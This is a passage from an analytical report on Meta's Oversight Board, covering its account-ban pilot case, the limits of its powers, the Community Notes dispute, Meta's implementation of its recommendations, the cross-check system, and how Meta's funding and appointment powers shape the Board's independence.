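Users often care more about losing an account than about losing a post. A banned shopkeeper may lose her customers, and other users lose their photos and contacts. But the charter gives users no right to appeal the loss of an account to the Board. Michael McConnell, a Board member, wrote in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that he heard "a constant drumbeat" of complaints about accounts while the Board's "hands were tied".

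In January 2026 the Board accepted its first case about a permanent account ban, as a pilot. Meta had referred the case, which it said in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) created tension between safety, free expression and dignity. The banned Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it, and others contained sexual abuse of her and an anti-gay slur.

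The Board upheld the ban in June, 135 days after announcing the case, but criticized how Meta had reached that decision. According to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), Meta acted on the threats only after the journalist had complained to people she knew at the company. The Board also found that Meta's web pages gave different thresholds for a 30-day restriction, five strikes on one page and ten on another. Instagram also had almost no intermediate penalties. It could stop users from broadcasting live or ban them permanently, but it did not suspend them temporarily. Meta answered every question the Board asked, an improvement on 2021.

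Still, Meta had picked a case it was very likely to win, since few people would defend an account that threatened to have a journalist shot. But the more than 750 public comments the Board received came largely from people who did not know why Meta had banned them or thought it had made a mistake. Many said Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child sexual exploitation. A ruling on the bullseye posts could do little for them directly.

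Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations, which Meta would have had to answer within 60 days. It instead published principles for the whole industry, such as giving users detailed reasons for a ban and a fair appeal. The Board expects to make formal recommendations in later cases, but McConnell noted that it still has no mandate to accept cases about accounts. He also credited Meta with doing more than most of its competitors, including launching an AI assistant that helps users see why Meta removed their content and how to appeal.

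In both account cases, the Board could rule only because Meta had invited it to. Being able to widen its overseer's powers one case at a time is good in that it lets a company try out more oversight easily, but it also lets the company choose the cases that suit it.

### What the Board cannot decide

Under the charter, the Board has no powers beyond those listed there. The table compares its powers over different kinds of decision.

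| Meta's decision | What the Board can do |
|---|---|
| Whether a post stays up on Facebook, Instagram or Threads | Make a binding ruling |
| Whether to ban an account | Rule if Meta refers the case |
| What the content rules say | Recommend changes, which Meta must answer |
| How the feed ranks posts | Recommend changes when a case raises the subject |
| Which advertisements to run | Recommend changes; the bylaws offer users appeals over advertisements only "in the future" |
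| What to allow on WhatsApp or Messenger | Nothing binding, because the bylaws exclude both services |
| Whether to launch or withdraw a product | Give an opinion |

The Board can't give Meta orders about ranking, advertising or new products, which are how Meta makes its money. It does sometimes raise these subjects. In the account-ban case, some members asked whether Meta's design rewards provocateurs, and the Board wrote that Meta should review how its design choices promote behaviour that its own policies prohibit. But it made the point in passing, in a decision without formal recommendations.

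Meta also writes the rules that the Board applies. Under the charter, the Board reviews posts against Meta's content policies and values, paying particular attention to human rights norms on free expression. If Meta allows an insult that it used to forbid, the Board has to start from the new policy in its next case about that insult. It can criticise the policy on human rights grounds and recommend a different one, but it can't strike the policy down as a constitutional court strikes down a law. Meta loosened its rules in January 2025. MLex's *Meta’s policy changes reflected in new user appeal cases, Oversight Board says* reports that the Board's decisions in 11 user appeals were its first to reflect the changes.

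Meta has some control over the Board's procedures too. It can rewrite the part of the bylaws on what users may appeal if it first consults the Board and gets the agreement of the trustees who oversee the Board's finances. But Meta needs the consent of two thirds of the Board's members to take away an authority granted in the part of the bylaws on Meta's duties, and the consent of a majority to change the charter.

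The Board is fairly frank about all this in its five-year report, which describes its dealings with Meta as "continuous advocacy and negotiation" and admits that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like". The report says that the Board found opportunities to improve "a limited number of Meta's products", and argues that companies should ask an oversight body for advice while they are still designing a feature. It also says, apparently correctly, that no other platform has set up anything similar and that no other outside body can question Meta and get answers in the same way.

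### Fact-checking and Community Notes

The dispute over fact-checking shows what happens when the Board disagrees with a policy Meta wants. For years Meta had paid outside organisations to check posts and rate the false ones. In January 2025 it announced it would replace this programme in the United States with Community Notes, in which users write the context that appears under a misleading post. Meta publishes a note only when contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

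Meta argued that professional fact-checkers, like everyone else, have biases, that these affected what they chose to check, and that a programme meant to inform people had too often become a way to censor them. The company also said that its moderation had grown too complicated and was removing too many harmless posts. This position had some merit. The Board itself had spent four years telling Meta that it was taking down too much political speech, and a note that people on both sides accept may persuade readers who would dismiss a fact-checker. But such a note may appear late or never, particularly where the two sides agree on very little.

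It isn't publicly known whether the Board had any warning. The bylaws allow Meta to ask the Board for a policy advisory opinion before changing a policy, and both the request and the opinion become public once the Board has given its opinion. The Board gave no policy advisory opinion on the changes before the January announcement. Meta may have told some members privately, but there is no public evidence that it asked for the Board's advice. Meta's safety council and civil rights advisers both complained that the company had not consulted them. Even with months of notice, the Board could have objected to the changes but could not have stopped them.

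Meta did consult the Board on the next step, expanding Community Notes outside the United States. The Board accepted the request for an opinion in the second half of 2025. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), the opinion was to cover which factors the company should consider in the rollout and how to weigh them "in a scalable manner".

Meta was asking how to expand the notes, not whether to expand them or whether they were good enough to replace fact-checkers. Narrow questions can be useful because a company can act on the answers more easily, and the Board's members know a lot about how countries differ. But the request left the larger decision, the one people were arguing about, to Meta.

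In its March 2026 opinion, the Board warned that a global rollout risked harming human rights in politically polarised countries and during tense elections, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Like all policy advisory opinions, it was not binding.

Meta went ahead with tests abroad on 9 September 2026, starting with 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries, The Straits Times reported. The company said it hoped the notes would become the standard way to add context to misleading posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, which would end the need for the fact-checking programme there, but it gave no timeline.

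The Board objected the next day, urging Meta "not to consider community notes a direct replacement for fact-checking". It argued that the notes often rely on fact-checkers' work. If that is right, closing the programme would also make the notes worse. The Board asked Meta only to use the notes alongside its other tools. AFP's report includes no reply from Meta to the objection. AFP discloses that it is one of the organisations Meta pays to check facts in the region, so it has a stake in the outcome.

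This time the advice came more than five months before Meta's decision, so the second question is whether the decision moved towards it. One clue is that the 16 countries Meta chose are all the Spanish-speaking countries on the Latin American mainland, from Uruguay, a stable democracy, to Nicaragua, whose government has jailed and exiled its critics. If Meta had screened countries for political risk, it would probably have left out at least a few of them. It seems much more likely that Meta chose them by language.

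Meta may want to use these tests to see how the notes perform in difficult places before it decides where to keep them. It has not yet closed the Latin American fact-checking programme. It may also have changed the design of the notes in response to the opinion, in ways that don't appear in a list of countries. But on the main question, whether notes should replace fact-checkers, Meta's stated aim in September was the opposite of what the Board wanted.

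In October the Oversight Board (2026) issued another statement, this time about elections. Meta had wrongly removed the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, shortly before the midterm elections. In Brazil it had wrongly applied its fraud rules to the advertising accounts of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election. The Board said that Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the first error, and that expert reviewers should have handled the second.

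After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta to create a way of measuring how well it protects elections and to share the results. Meta reported in June 2025 that it had built a framework with eight parts. Sixteen months later, the Board complained that Meta still published figures such as the number of accounts it had removed, which don't show whether its efforts work.

The Board published its criticism as a statement on its website, reminding Meta of its 2025 promise to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. The Board could do little else, because users have no right to appeal to it over a lost account or a blocked advertising account, and Meta had not referred either case. Meta has no duty to answer the statement.

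## How many of the Oversight Board's recommendations Meta carries out

The Board's main way of changing anything larger than a single post is to issue formal recommendations, which Meta must answer. Meta and the Board both publish headline success rates of 75% to 80%. By the Board's stricter count, which requires published proof, Meta had fully carried out 60 of 317 recommendations (19%) by August 2025, and had carried out 34% at least partly.

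### From recommendation to closure

Most recommendations come from a case about a single post. For example, in July 2022 a Facebook user posted a cartoon of Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, with a caption that included "marg bar Khamenei". The phrase literally means "death to Khamenei", but Iranian protesters use it to mean "down with Khamenei". Meta removed the post as a threat. The Board overturned the removal in January 2023 and recommended that Meta let people use the slogan in the context of protests and cancel the penalties it had wrongly imposed.

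The Board also said it would treat the recommendation as implemented once Meta disclosed how much content it had restored and how many accounts this affected. The Board learned to set such tests from early misunderstandings, which four members of its staff describe in a 2024 paper (Shiffman, Miller and colleagues, in *Burden of Proof*). In one early case, the Board asked for a report on how Meta had enforced all its rules during the pandemic, and Meta replied with a promise about COVID-19 misinformation. The Board now also tries to ask for one change at a time, and after publishing a recommendation, it discusses the meaning with Meta.

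In its public reply, due within 60 days, Meta gives each recommendation one of five labels, which it defines in Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*.

| Meta's label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Implementing fully | Meta agrees, and has done or will do all of it |
| Implementing in part | Meta agrees with the overall aim, and has done or will do related work |
| Assessing feasibility | Meta is studying whether to do it |
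| Work Meta already does | Meta thinks its existing practice is enough |
| No further action | Meta will not do it, because it disagrees or thinks it impractical |

The Board rates Meta's first reply to a recommendation on whether it addresses every part, gives a timeline and commits to action. Just over half of these replies fell short of the top rating because they had no timeline, according to Shiffman and colleagues. Meta then reports on its progress twice a year. It used to report every quarter, but said that reporting less often would leave its teams more time to carry out the recommendations.

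Meta closes a recommendation by marking it "complete" or "no further updates". "Complete" means Meta has done what it promised in its reply, which may be less than the Board asked for. The Board keeps a separate record based on evidence. The table gives the Board's definitions, the percentages Shiffman and colleagues reported for December 2023, and later figures, up to August 2025, from the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report*.

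| Board's label | Meaning | Dec 2023 | Aug 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation demonstrated | Published information confirms that Meta did it | 17% | 60 (19%) |
| Partial implementation demonstrated | Meta has proved that it did a central part | 10% | 47 (15%) |
| Progress reported | Meta has committed to it but not shown that it has finished | 33% | 89 (28%) |
| Reported as done, or as existing work, without proof | The Board has only Meta's word | 19% | 47 (15%) |
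| Declined after feasibility assessment | Meta studied it and then refused | 5% | 12 (4%) |
| Declined | Meta refused in its reply | 15%, with the next row | 34 (11%) |
| Omitted or reframed | Meta did not respond, or turned it into a different request | See above | 26 (8%) |
| Awaiting first response | The 60 days have not run out | 1% | Not listed |

### What the headline figures include

Meta said in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it had committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. Meta (2022) gave the equivalent figure as 75% of 130 recommendations. These percentages count every recommendation Meta has not declined, including those it has carried out, those it has promised to carry out and those it is still considering.

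Meta can leave a recommendation under assessment for more than a year. In April 2025 the Board made 17 recommendations about the January overhaul of Meta's rules, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). One was to remove the word "transgenderism" from the hateful conduct policy, because the Board thought the policy should use neutral language. Meta replied in June 2025 that it was assessing feasibility, and its public table still listed the recommendation that way in August 2026. Since deleting a word is not technically difficult, Meta presumably either has not decided or does not want to announce a refusal, but the recommendation still counts towards the 80%.

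The Board's headline figure has a similar problem. Its annual report gave 74% as the share of recommendations that Meta had implemented, was working on or said it was already doing. The four favourable rows of the table add up to slightly more, 243 of 317, or 77%. In its five-year report, published in December 2025, the Board wrote that Meta "has implemented 75%" of its more than 300 recommendations, which its own table doesn't support. Even if the Board accepted every claim that Meta made without proof, the total would be 154, or 49%, and that includes some things Meta says it was doing anyway.

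About a third is therefore the most defensible adoption rate. It may be too low, because Meta has probably done some of the work it hasn't proved and has had little time to act on recent recommendations. If the 89 recommendations still in progress are excluded, Meta had proved that it fully or partly carried out 47% of the remaining 226, up from 41% in December 2023. Most of that increase came from partial implementation. Meta had also declined, omitted or reframed 72 recommendations, more than it had fully implemented.

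None of these rates measures how often the Board's recommendations led Meta to do something it would not have done otherwise. Meta comes closest to admitting that a recommendation changed nothing when it labels it "work Meta already does", although it may use that label for practices that the Board considers inadequate.

### What Meta counts as complete

Meta's appendix to its report on the second half of 2025 shows how this works for individual recommendations. Meta listed 89 of them.

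| Subject | Complete | In progress | Long term | No further updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| Content rules | 6 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 43 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 9 | 1 | 30 |
| All | 21 | 49 | 17 | 2 | 89 |

By the end of the half-year, Meta had completed 24% of the recommendations on the list, and 74% were still open. These percentages don't show how often Meta has adopted the Board's recommendations over its whole history, because the list covers only 27% of the 326 recommendations Meta had answered. It leaves out those Meta had stopped reporting on, including some it had already carried out and some it had refused.

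Meta had marked 14 recommendations on transparency and content rules as complete. It classed 11 as partly implemented and only three, all from one case about child marriage, as fully implemented. Several of the 14 did not meet the Board's test.

| What the Board asked for | How Meta would show it was done | What Meta did before marking it complete |
|---|---|---|
| Quick access to Meta's new research database for people who had used its old one, CrowdTangle | A list of former users, and evidence that at least 75% got access within three weeks | Launched an application portal; declined to share the list, citing privacy |
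| A new database at least as useful as CrowdTangle | A survey in which at least 75% of users said they could do their research with it | Added data and features, and published a log of changes |
| Research on whether penalties deter accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation | A published summary of the results | Pointed to updated policy pages and internal changes |
| A ban on sexualised fake photos in the policy on sexual exploitation instead of the one on bullying | The ban appears in the new place | Left the ban where it was, but clarified that the exploitation policy covers AI-generated images |

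The last of these seems reasonable. Meta argued that the two policies deal with different harms, and the clarification may protect victims as well as the Board's version would have. The second is much less convincing. A log of new features shows that Meta worked on the database, but not whether researchers could use it, which is what the Board wanted to know.

Meta can also withdraw a promise. The Board asked for a way to correct notices that misidentified which rule a user had broken. Meta first agreed to do this in part, then decided that such errors were too rare to justify the resources. It gave a clear reason, but counting the original promise as a success would have been a mistake.

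Meta's newest replies follow a similar pattern. By August 2026, it had answered 24 recommendations since the start of the year, according to its own table. It promised to implement four fully and 11 in part, was assessing three, said it already did four and refused two. One of the 11 was the Board's advice on taking Community Notes abroad, which Meta answered three months before its Latin American tests began.

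A comparison of this table with Meta's version from June shows that Meta closed at least 11 recommendations in about two months. It marked seven as complete and said it would give no further updates on four that it had described as existing work.

### What changed for users

Meta can fully implement a recommendation without making a difference to anyone, so the Board asks for data on the effects as well as proof of the change. It often struggles to get either. Naomi Shiffman, who led the Board's data team, said in Platformer's *Meta's data dance with its Oversight Board* that some parts of Meta were slow with everybody, but that the staff she dealt with were "fighting for us hard". Meta's *Tracking the Oversight Board's Impact* listed 12 completed impact assessments by October 2025, about one for every 27 recommendations, and most relied on Meta's internal data.

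Meta told the Board that it had followed the recommendation on the Iranian slogan "marg bar Khamenei" but gave no evidence, so the Board's staff tested this using CrowdTangle, which covered only public posts. In October 2022, before the ruling, a consultancy had collected posts from 17 July to 17 October that contained the slogan. The staff later repeated the search for the same dates. Meta had probably removed and then restored any post that appeared only in the second search.

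Shiffman and colleagues reported nearly 30% more posts on Instagram, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002), but no significant difference on Facebook (p = 0.93). The Board's five-year report includes the Instagram result, as 29%, but not the Facebook one.

The Instagram increase in the staff's paper was 18 posts, from 84 to 102, or 21%. The staff had excluded ten accounts, with one post each, that appeared in the first search but not the second, because they couldn't tell why the accounts had disappeared. Excluding them makes a rise more likely, since it removes losses and keeps gains. With those ten posts included, the rise would be only 9%. Shiffman and colleagues warn that the sample was small and that they could not be sure Meta had restored the posts.

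The test suggests that Meta restored some posts, which had attracted 111,000 likes, comments and other interactions. Meta also changed its position on the slogan after the Board told it to, which is fairly good evidence that the Board influenced the rule. But the result is much weaker than "a 29% increase" suggests.

The Arabic word "shaheed", which roughly means "martyr", used to account for more removals under Meta's rules than any other single word. Meta had treated it as praise whenever users applied it to someone on its list of dangerous people. In 2024 the Board recommended that Meta stop doing this unless there were other signs of violence or praise, and Meta adopted most of the advice. The Board's data team then found a 19.5% increase in widely viewed daily posts containing the word.

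The sample of 31,498 posts was far larger than the one for the Iranian slogan, but the comparison, between March to August 2024 and October 2024 to April 2025, was worse. Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, in late September 2024 and Yahya Sinwar, the leader of Hamas, in October, so many Arabic speakers would have written about martyrs in the second period under any rules. The policy change was still substantial, because Meta accepted a greater risk of leaving up praise for terrorists in order to remove less ordinary speech.

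In a case about Abdullah Öcalan, the imprisoned founder of the Kurdish militant group PKK, the Board asked Meta to tell users when it had removed their posts at a government's request. Turner reported that notification rates rose over one year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram, and that the rate for posts restricted under local law was approaching 100%. Meta did not give the starting rates or say whether it meant per cent or percentage points. The Facebook figure could mean a rise from 50% to about 55%, or from 85% to 94%.

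Users clearly benefit from knowing that a government asked for the removal, but European law may be part of the explanation. When Meta closed a related recommendation from the same case, to publish the number of government requests, it mainly cited the reports it files under the European Union's Digital Services Act.

Meta started labelling AI-made content in May 2024, after the Board had recommended labels in a case about an altered video of President Biden. Over 29 days that October, users saw 360 million labelled posts on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram. They clicked for more information on about one in 60 of these posts on Facebook and one in 25 on Instagram.

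These figures show that Meta built the feature and that some people used it, but not whether the labels stopped anyone from believing a fake. Finding that out would require comparing people who saw a label with similar people who didn't. Meta also had its own reasons to label fakes in a year of major elections. In September 2026, the Board called Meta's rules on deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate", as Bell (2026) reported for Engadget. Four months earlier, Meta had refused the Board's request for a separate set of rules on AI-generated content.

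Other assessments count how many people used a new feature. Meta now lets users avoid a penalty for a first, minor offence by completing a short lesson. Nearly three million people started a lesson in three months of 2025, and more than 80% finished. Meta also improved its detection of breast-cancer posts, which it had been removing as nudity. It sent 2,500 posts to human reviewers in a month instead of removing them automatically, and a second new system sent another 1,000. Meta wouldn't say how many such posts it still removed, so the Board couldn't tell how much of the problem Meta had fixed.

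### Cross-check

Cross-check is Meta's system of extra review for prominent accounts. Meta may remove an ordinary user's post at once if it breaks a rule, but if the user is a politician or celebrity on a cross-check list, staff review the post again first. The stated purpose is to avoid embarrassing mistakes, and wrongly deleting a news report can do real harm. But a post could stay up for days awaiting review, and sometimes for weeks or months when there was a backlog. By then, a threat or an intimate picture shared without consent would have done most of its damage.

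The public learned about Meta's cross-check program from a whistleblower and The Wall Street Journal in 2021. In December 2022, the Board published an opinion on it with 32 recommendations. The Verge reported in March 2023 that Meta had agreed to adopt 11 fully and 15 in part. Meta had refused or not yet decided on the other six.

| Issue | Result |
|---|---|
| Delays in review | Accepted; Meta reported a large fall in waiting times |
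| How Meta builds and audits its lists | Accepted at least in part; Meta changed its criteria and monitoring |
| Naming the accounts that get protection | Refused |
| Keeping Meta's public policy teams out of decisions about who is on the lists | First under assessment, then accepted in part; still open at the end of 2025 |
| Regular reviews of the slowest cases and of prominent rule-breaking posts | Accepted fully; still open at the end of 2025 |
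| Annual figures on errors and delays | Accepted in part; still open at the end of 2025 |

Meta reported an impressive reduction in delays. For 90% of the tasks in the cross-check queues, the time to a final decision fell by 96% between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023. The figure is Meta's own and leaves out the other 10% of tasks, which might include the slowest. Meta had also been under pressure over cross-check for more than a year before the Board's opinion. Still, the timing roughly fits the Board having had an influence, and the improvement required more than a change in policy wording.

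Meta has done less about who gets the protection. Its public policy teams deal with governments, so they have a reason to keep politicians happy. The Board wanted specialists independent of those teams to choose the accounts. Three years later, Meta described a new process in which regional staff could nominate accounts before important local events. This probably makes the choices better informed, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

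Outsiders also can't check how well the system works. In its report for late 2025, Meta said it could now calculate many of the figures the Board had asked for, but was still validating them and would then decide how to share "core metrics". It is reasonable to check data before publishing them, but by then the Board had been waiting for three years.

The cross-check case therefore shows more influence than the safety councils' record does. The Board obtained information that Meta had kept private, and Meta changed an important internal process. But the Board made less progress when it asked Meta to give up control over the cross-check lists or make public who was on them.

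### Whether Meta accepts the cheap advice

If companies mostly follow advice that takes little effort or money, Meta should carry out such recommendations more often than others. The most detailed published data come from the Board's staff. By December 2023, changes to the wording of content rules made up 51% of the recommendations that Meta had verifiably carried out at least in part, but 28% of those still in progress. Changes to enforcement, such as how software and reviewers apply the rules, made up 29% and 47%, respectively.

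Based on these shares and the totals, Meta had carried out roughly 60% of the recommendations on the wording of rules, 40% on transparency and a third on enforcement, counting only recommendations that were verified or in progress. Shiffman and colleagues explain that enforcement changes usually need more resources and involve several teams.

This fits the prediction but doesn't prove it. Anyone can check a change to a public rule, whereas Meta has to release internal data to prove a change in enforcement, so some of the gap may reflect how easy each change is to verify. The calculation also leaves out recommendations Meta refused. In Meta's list for late 2025, 14% of the recommendations on content rules were complete, the lowest share of any category, compared with 23% for enforcement. Meta may have already finished the easy content-rule recommendations and removed them from the list.

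One case shows more directly how the resources a recommendation requires affect Meta's response. Meta had removed an Indigenous artist's picture as hate speech, although the picture condemned crimes against Indigenous people. The Board asked Meta to measure how often its reviewers made this kind of mistake. Meta replied that experts would have to label a large sample by hand. Thirteen months after the recommendation, it instead gave the Board a general accuracy figure for all hate speech, which could not be used to tell how often this kind of mistake occurred. Shiffman and colleagues concluded that Meta had declined to do the work because it would take resources from things the company considered more important.

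Money and staff time don't explain every refusal. In August 2026 Meta refused to explain how it weighs the factors that decide whether a rule-breaking post is newsworthy enough to stay up. The explanation would take little work to write, but it would make it easier to accuse Meta of inconsistency. The Board also reports that Meta has not published the accuracy data the Board requested after Meta wrongly removed posts about abortion in the United States. Meta may be reluctant to disclose information, even numbers it already has, because disclosure gives critics better evidence.

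Of the 24 recommendations that Meta answered in the first part of 2026, only the advice on Community Notes concerned whether to launch a product, how to rank the feed or which advertising to sell. Most were about rules, labels, review queues and explanations to users. Some of these could be expensive, such as labelling AI-made content reliably on every platform. But carrying out all 24 would barely have affected Meta's main sources of income.

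### The critics and the Board's defence

The strongest criticism of the Board concerns the subjects on which it made no recommendations. In Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, published for the Board's fifth anniversary, Casey Newton argued that the Board had met the revelations of 2025 with timid statements or, more often, silence. These included reports that Meta's rules had let its chatbots engage in "sensual" roleplay with children, and that the company had projected internally that it would earn $16 billion in 2024 from scams and advertisements for banned goods. Meta disputes much of this reporting.

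Adoption rates don't measure this failure because they count only the recommendations the Board made, and it made none about scam advertisements. A cautious Board could therefore have a higher adoption rate than one that made recommendations Meta was likely to reject.

Paolo Carozza, one of the Board's co-chairs, accepted part of the criticism. He told Newton that comparing the Board to a court had "constrained us", because courts wait for cases and don't comment on events. He also said that decisions on single posts mean little unless the Board connects them to wider problems. The Board has since become more outspoken. In October 2026, for example, it issued a statement on Meta's handling of elections that did not depend on a case.

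Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University who has studied the Board since its creation, gave it a C. She was disappointed but thought the project was worthwhile. Before the Board existed, she said, a campaign group with a complaint had to find someone who knew someone at Facebook. Such groups can now submit their views openly to a body that Meta has to answer. Adoption rates don't capture this benefit, which is greatest in countries whose problems rarely reach the American press.

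Carozza also argues that the Board does the most good outside the United States. Newton took a darker view of this, suggesting that the Board may succeed mainly where Meta's leaders care least about the outcome. The two explanations are compatible, because a change to the rules on "shaheed" can matter to millions of Arabic speakers while causing Meta little political trouble in Washington.

The Board argues that even advice Meta refuses can draw public attention to a problem and lead Meta to act later. This is plausible but hard to test, since Meta could have acted for other reasons. There is better evidence of the Board's influence from 2021, when it recommended an independent review after complaints that Facebook was biased in moderating posts about Israel and the Palestinians. Meta commissioned the review from Business for Social Responsibility, an advisory organisation. It found that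 Facebook's moderation in May 2021 appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression, and that Meta had missed antisemitic posts because it lacked language skills. Meta said it would hire more reviewers who knew the relevant dialects, and it introduced software to detect rule-breaking posts in Hebrew.

Meta did what the Board had recommended, and the result was embarrassing and expensive for the company. Other people had been complaining about the same bias, so the Board was not the only influence. But after the Board's recommendation, Meta paid outsiders to document its failures during a war, even though it had an obvious reason not to.

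## Who pays the advisers and who chooses them

Most safety advisers who are paid get their money, directly or indirectly, from the company they advise. Meta, for example, pays for the Oversight Board and also paid for a review the Board recommended, which embarrassed the company over Israel and the Palestinians. Company funding alone doesn't seem to explain weak advice, since drug companies pay the committees that monitor their trials, and those committees regularly get trials stopped. The source of the money seems to matter less than whether the company can cut it off after advice it dislikes, and what powers back the advisers.

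### Three kinds of dependence

An adviser can depend financially on a company that pays her a fee, gives a grant to the charity or university where she works, or funds the advisory body itself.

| Kind of dependence | How it could change advice | What would show that it did |
|---|---|---|
| Personal pay | A member avoids objections that might cost her the next contract | Critical members lose their contracts more often than agreeable ones |
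| Grants to the member's organisation | The organisation keeps quiet to protect its staff and programmes | It criticises its funder less than other companies that do the same thing |
| The body's budget | The body chooses safe subjects, or delays criticism until the company has renewed its funding | Criticism becomes rarer or milder before each renewal and recovers afterwards |

Personal pay may well be the least important of the three, though it attracts the most suspicion. A professor with a permanent job can do without a consulting fee, but the head of a small charity may have to lay people off if a platform stops funding the charity's largest programme, even if the platform has never paid her personally.

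Evidence on whether companies treat critical advisers differently is hard to get. Twitch, for example, paid its advisers, but it ended all nine contracts at once in 2024, so we can't tell from this case whether it treated critics differently.

### What Meta has paid the Oversight Board

In October 2019 Facebook created a trust in Delaware to hold the Board's money, so that Facebook would not pay the members itself. The trust owns a company that employs the staff and signs the members' contracts. Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) made the trust responsible for payroll, reviewing the annual budget, and formally appointing and removing members.

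Meta has announced four rounds of funding for its Oversight Board. Axios reported the first two in *Facebook spends $130 million to fund content oversight board* (2019) and *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022). The trust's chair described the third in the Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025), and the Board's co-chair, Carozza, announced the fourth in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*.

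| Date | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | $130 million | At least six years, under the bylaws |
| July 2022 | $150 million | Three years |
| 2024 | $30 million | Enough to fund the Board through 2027 |
| May 2026 | Not disclosed | Enough to fund the Board through 2028 |

The 2024 figure may be only the first instalment. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta had promised at least $30 million a year for three years. Even so, that guaranteed minimum was 40% lower than the 2022 commitment, which was worth $50 million a year.

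The Oversight Board Trust's *Deed of Amendment* (2023) bars Meta from taking back its gifts to the trust. If the trustees decide that the trust can no longer fulfil its purpose, whatever is left goes to organisations that protect free expression, and Meta helps to choose them.

Meta has no duty to give more money to the trust that funds the Oversight Board. The bank that administers the trust may recommend further funding, and Meta can accept or refuse the recommendation "in its sole and absolute discretion". Under the Board's bylaws, the trustees are responsible for requesting funding, and Meta will use the trust's annual reports, which cover how effectively the Board operates, to decide how much to give.

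Yoshino and Lemos list irrevocable funding among the minimum conditions for overseeing an AI company, because it prevents the company from punishing a decision by taking money back. But a body that needs a new payment every two or three years can still lose the next one. When Meta gave the $150 million, the Oversight Board called it "a vote of confidence" in the Board's work, which suggests that it might have to interpret a refusal as a loss of confidence.

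A large enough endowment would remove the problem. At $30 million a year and a 4% return after inflation, the Board would need about $750 million to support itself indefinitely. The funding Meta has publicly disclosed totals $310 million, and the Board has already spent much of that. The full endowment would equal less than two days of Meta's 2025 revenue. The trust would also need Meta's permission to invest more broadly, because its terms otherwise restrict it to a single fund of safe, short-term US government debt.

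### Cuts and the threat of closure

In April 2024 the Board told some of its staff that their jobs were at risk, according to Recruiting News Network's *Meta's oversight body prepares to lay off workers*. Stephen Neal, the trust's chair, called the cuts "targeted". He later wrote in the annual report that the Board had wanted to put its most effective work first. The Board published 65 decisions that year, up from 53 in 2023, so the cuts did not immediately reduce its output. But 31 were summary decisions, which presumably take less work and deal with posts where Meta has already admitted its mistake.

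The larger threat came in April 2026, when Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had told members it might stop paying after 2028. Meta had already cut the Board's funding significantly for 2026 and signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and staff expected more layoffs. Meta had also been referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board. That matters because the Board can rule on a banned account only if Meta asks it to.

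A month later, Carozza announced that the Board had funding through 2028 and that Meta would keep referring difficult cases and answering recommendations. This is consistent with everything Platformer reported. The funding was extended by only one year, Meta was reportedly considering ending it after 2028, and Carozza did not give the amount.

None of this shows that Meta was punishing the Board. Platformer mentions the company's need to save money for AI data centres and its shift from human to automated moderation, and either could explain the cuts. Meta's political priorities had also changed since 2019. The effect on the Board is much the same whatever Meta's motive.

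One option discussed was for the trust to break with Meta and set up a new body to do similar work for other platforms. The trust's purpose allows this, because a 2023 amendment extended it to "one or more online platforms". But under the same terms, the trustees need Meta's consent to form a new company, move money to another trust or amend the trust agreement, so the Board probably could not leave without Meta's help.

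### Who appoints the trustees and members

Meta's control over appointments is strongest at the top and gets weaker further down.

| Position | Who appoints them | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees | Meta, which also names the chair | Meta, without giving a reason, but only around the end of a term; Meta at any time after certain criminal accusations; the bank with the other trustees' consent |
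| Board members | The Board chooses them by majority vote; the trustees confirm or reject them | The trustees, only for breaking the code of conduct |
| Co-chairs | The existing co-chairs and the Board choose them; the managers confirm or reject them | The managers, without a vote of the Board |

The managers run the company that the trust owns. They are the trustees themselves and, since a recent change, the Board's co-chairs.

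Meta had more influence over the Oversight Board's membership at the start. Under the board's charter, it picked the first co-chairs alone and then chose the other original members jointly with them. Members now serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total, and the trustees automatically renew those who want to stay and have fulfilled their contracts. The charter forbids the trustees to remove anyone over a content decision.

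These are good protections for an individual member. Her contract sets her pay, which the bylaws don't disclose, and Meta can't lower it over a vote to restore a post. A trustee's position is less secure. Trustees earn $200,000 a year, or $220,000 for the chair, adjusted for inflation, and Meta can tell a trustee to resign after the first two years and then every three years.

Meta doesn't seem to have used this power much. The six trustees who signed the 2023 amendment were still the six listed in a 2025 version of the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed*. They include a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court and a former dean of Yale Law School, neither of whom seems especially likely to defer to Meta. Neal is also a director of Nvidia, which sells Meta many of its AI chips. This conflict of interest is rather remote, because trustees play no part in deciding cases.

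The recent change in who manages the Board may matter more. Trustees used to handle the budget while members handled cases. The co-chairs now help develop and approve the budget, and they still hear cases and take turns leading the committee that selects them. Neal argues that combining strategy, budget and operations will help the Board have more effect. It probably does make the Board easier to run, but it also means that some of the people who decide what to criticise now have to worry about the Board's costs.

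### Whether the Board goes easier on Meta before a renewal

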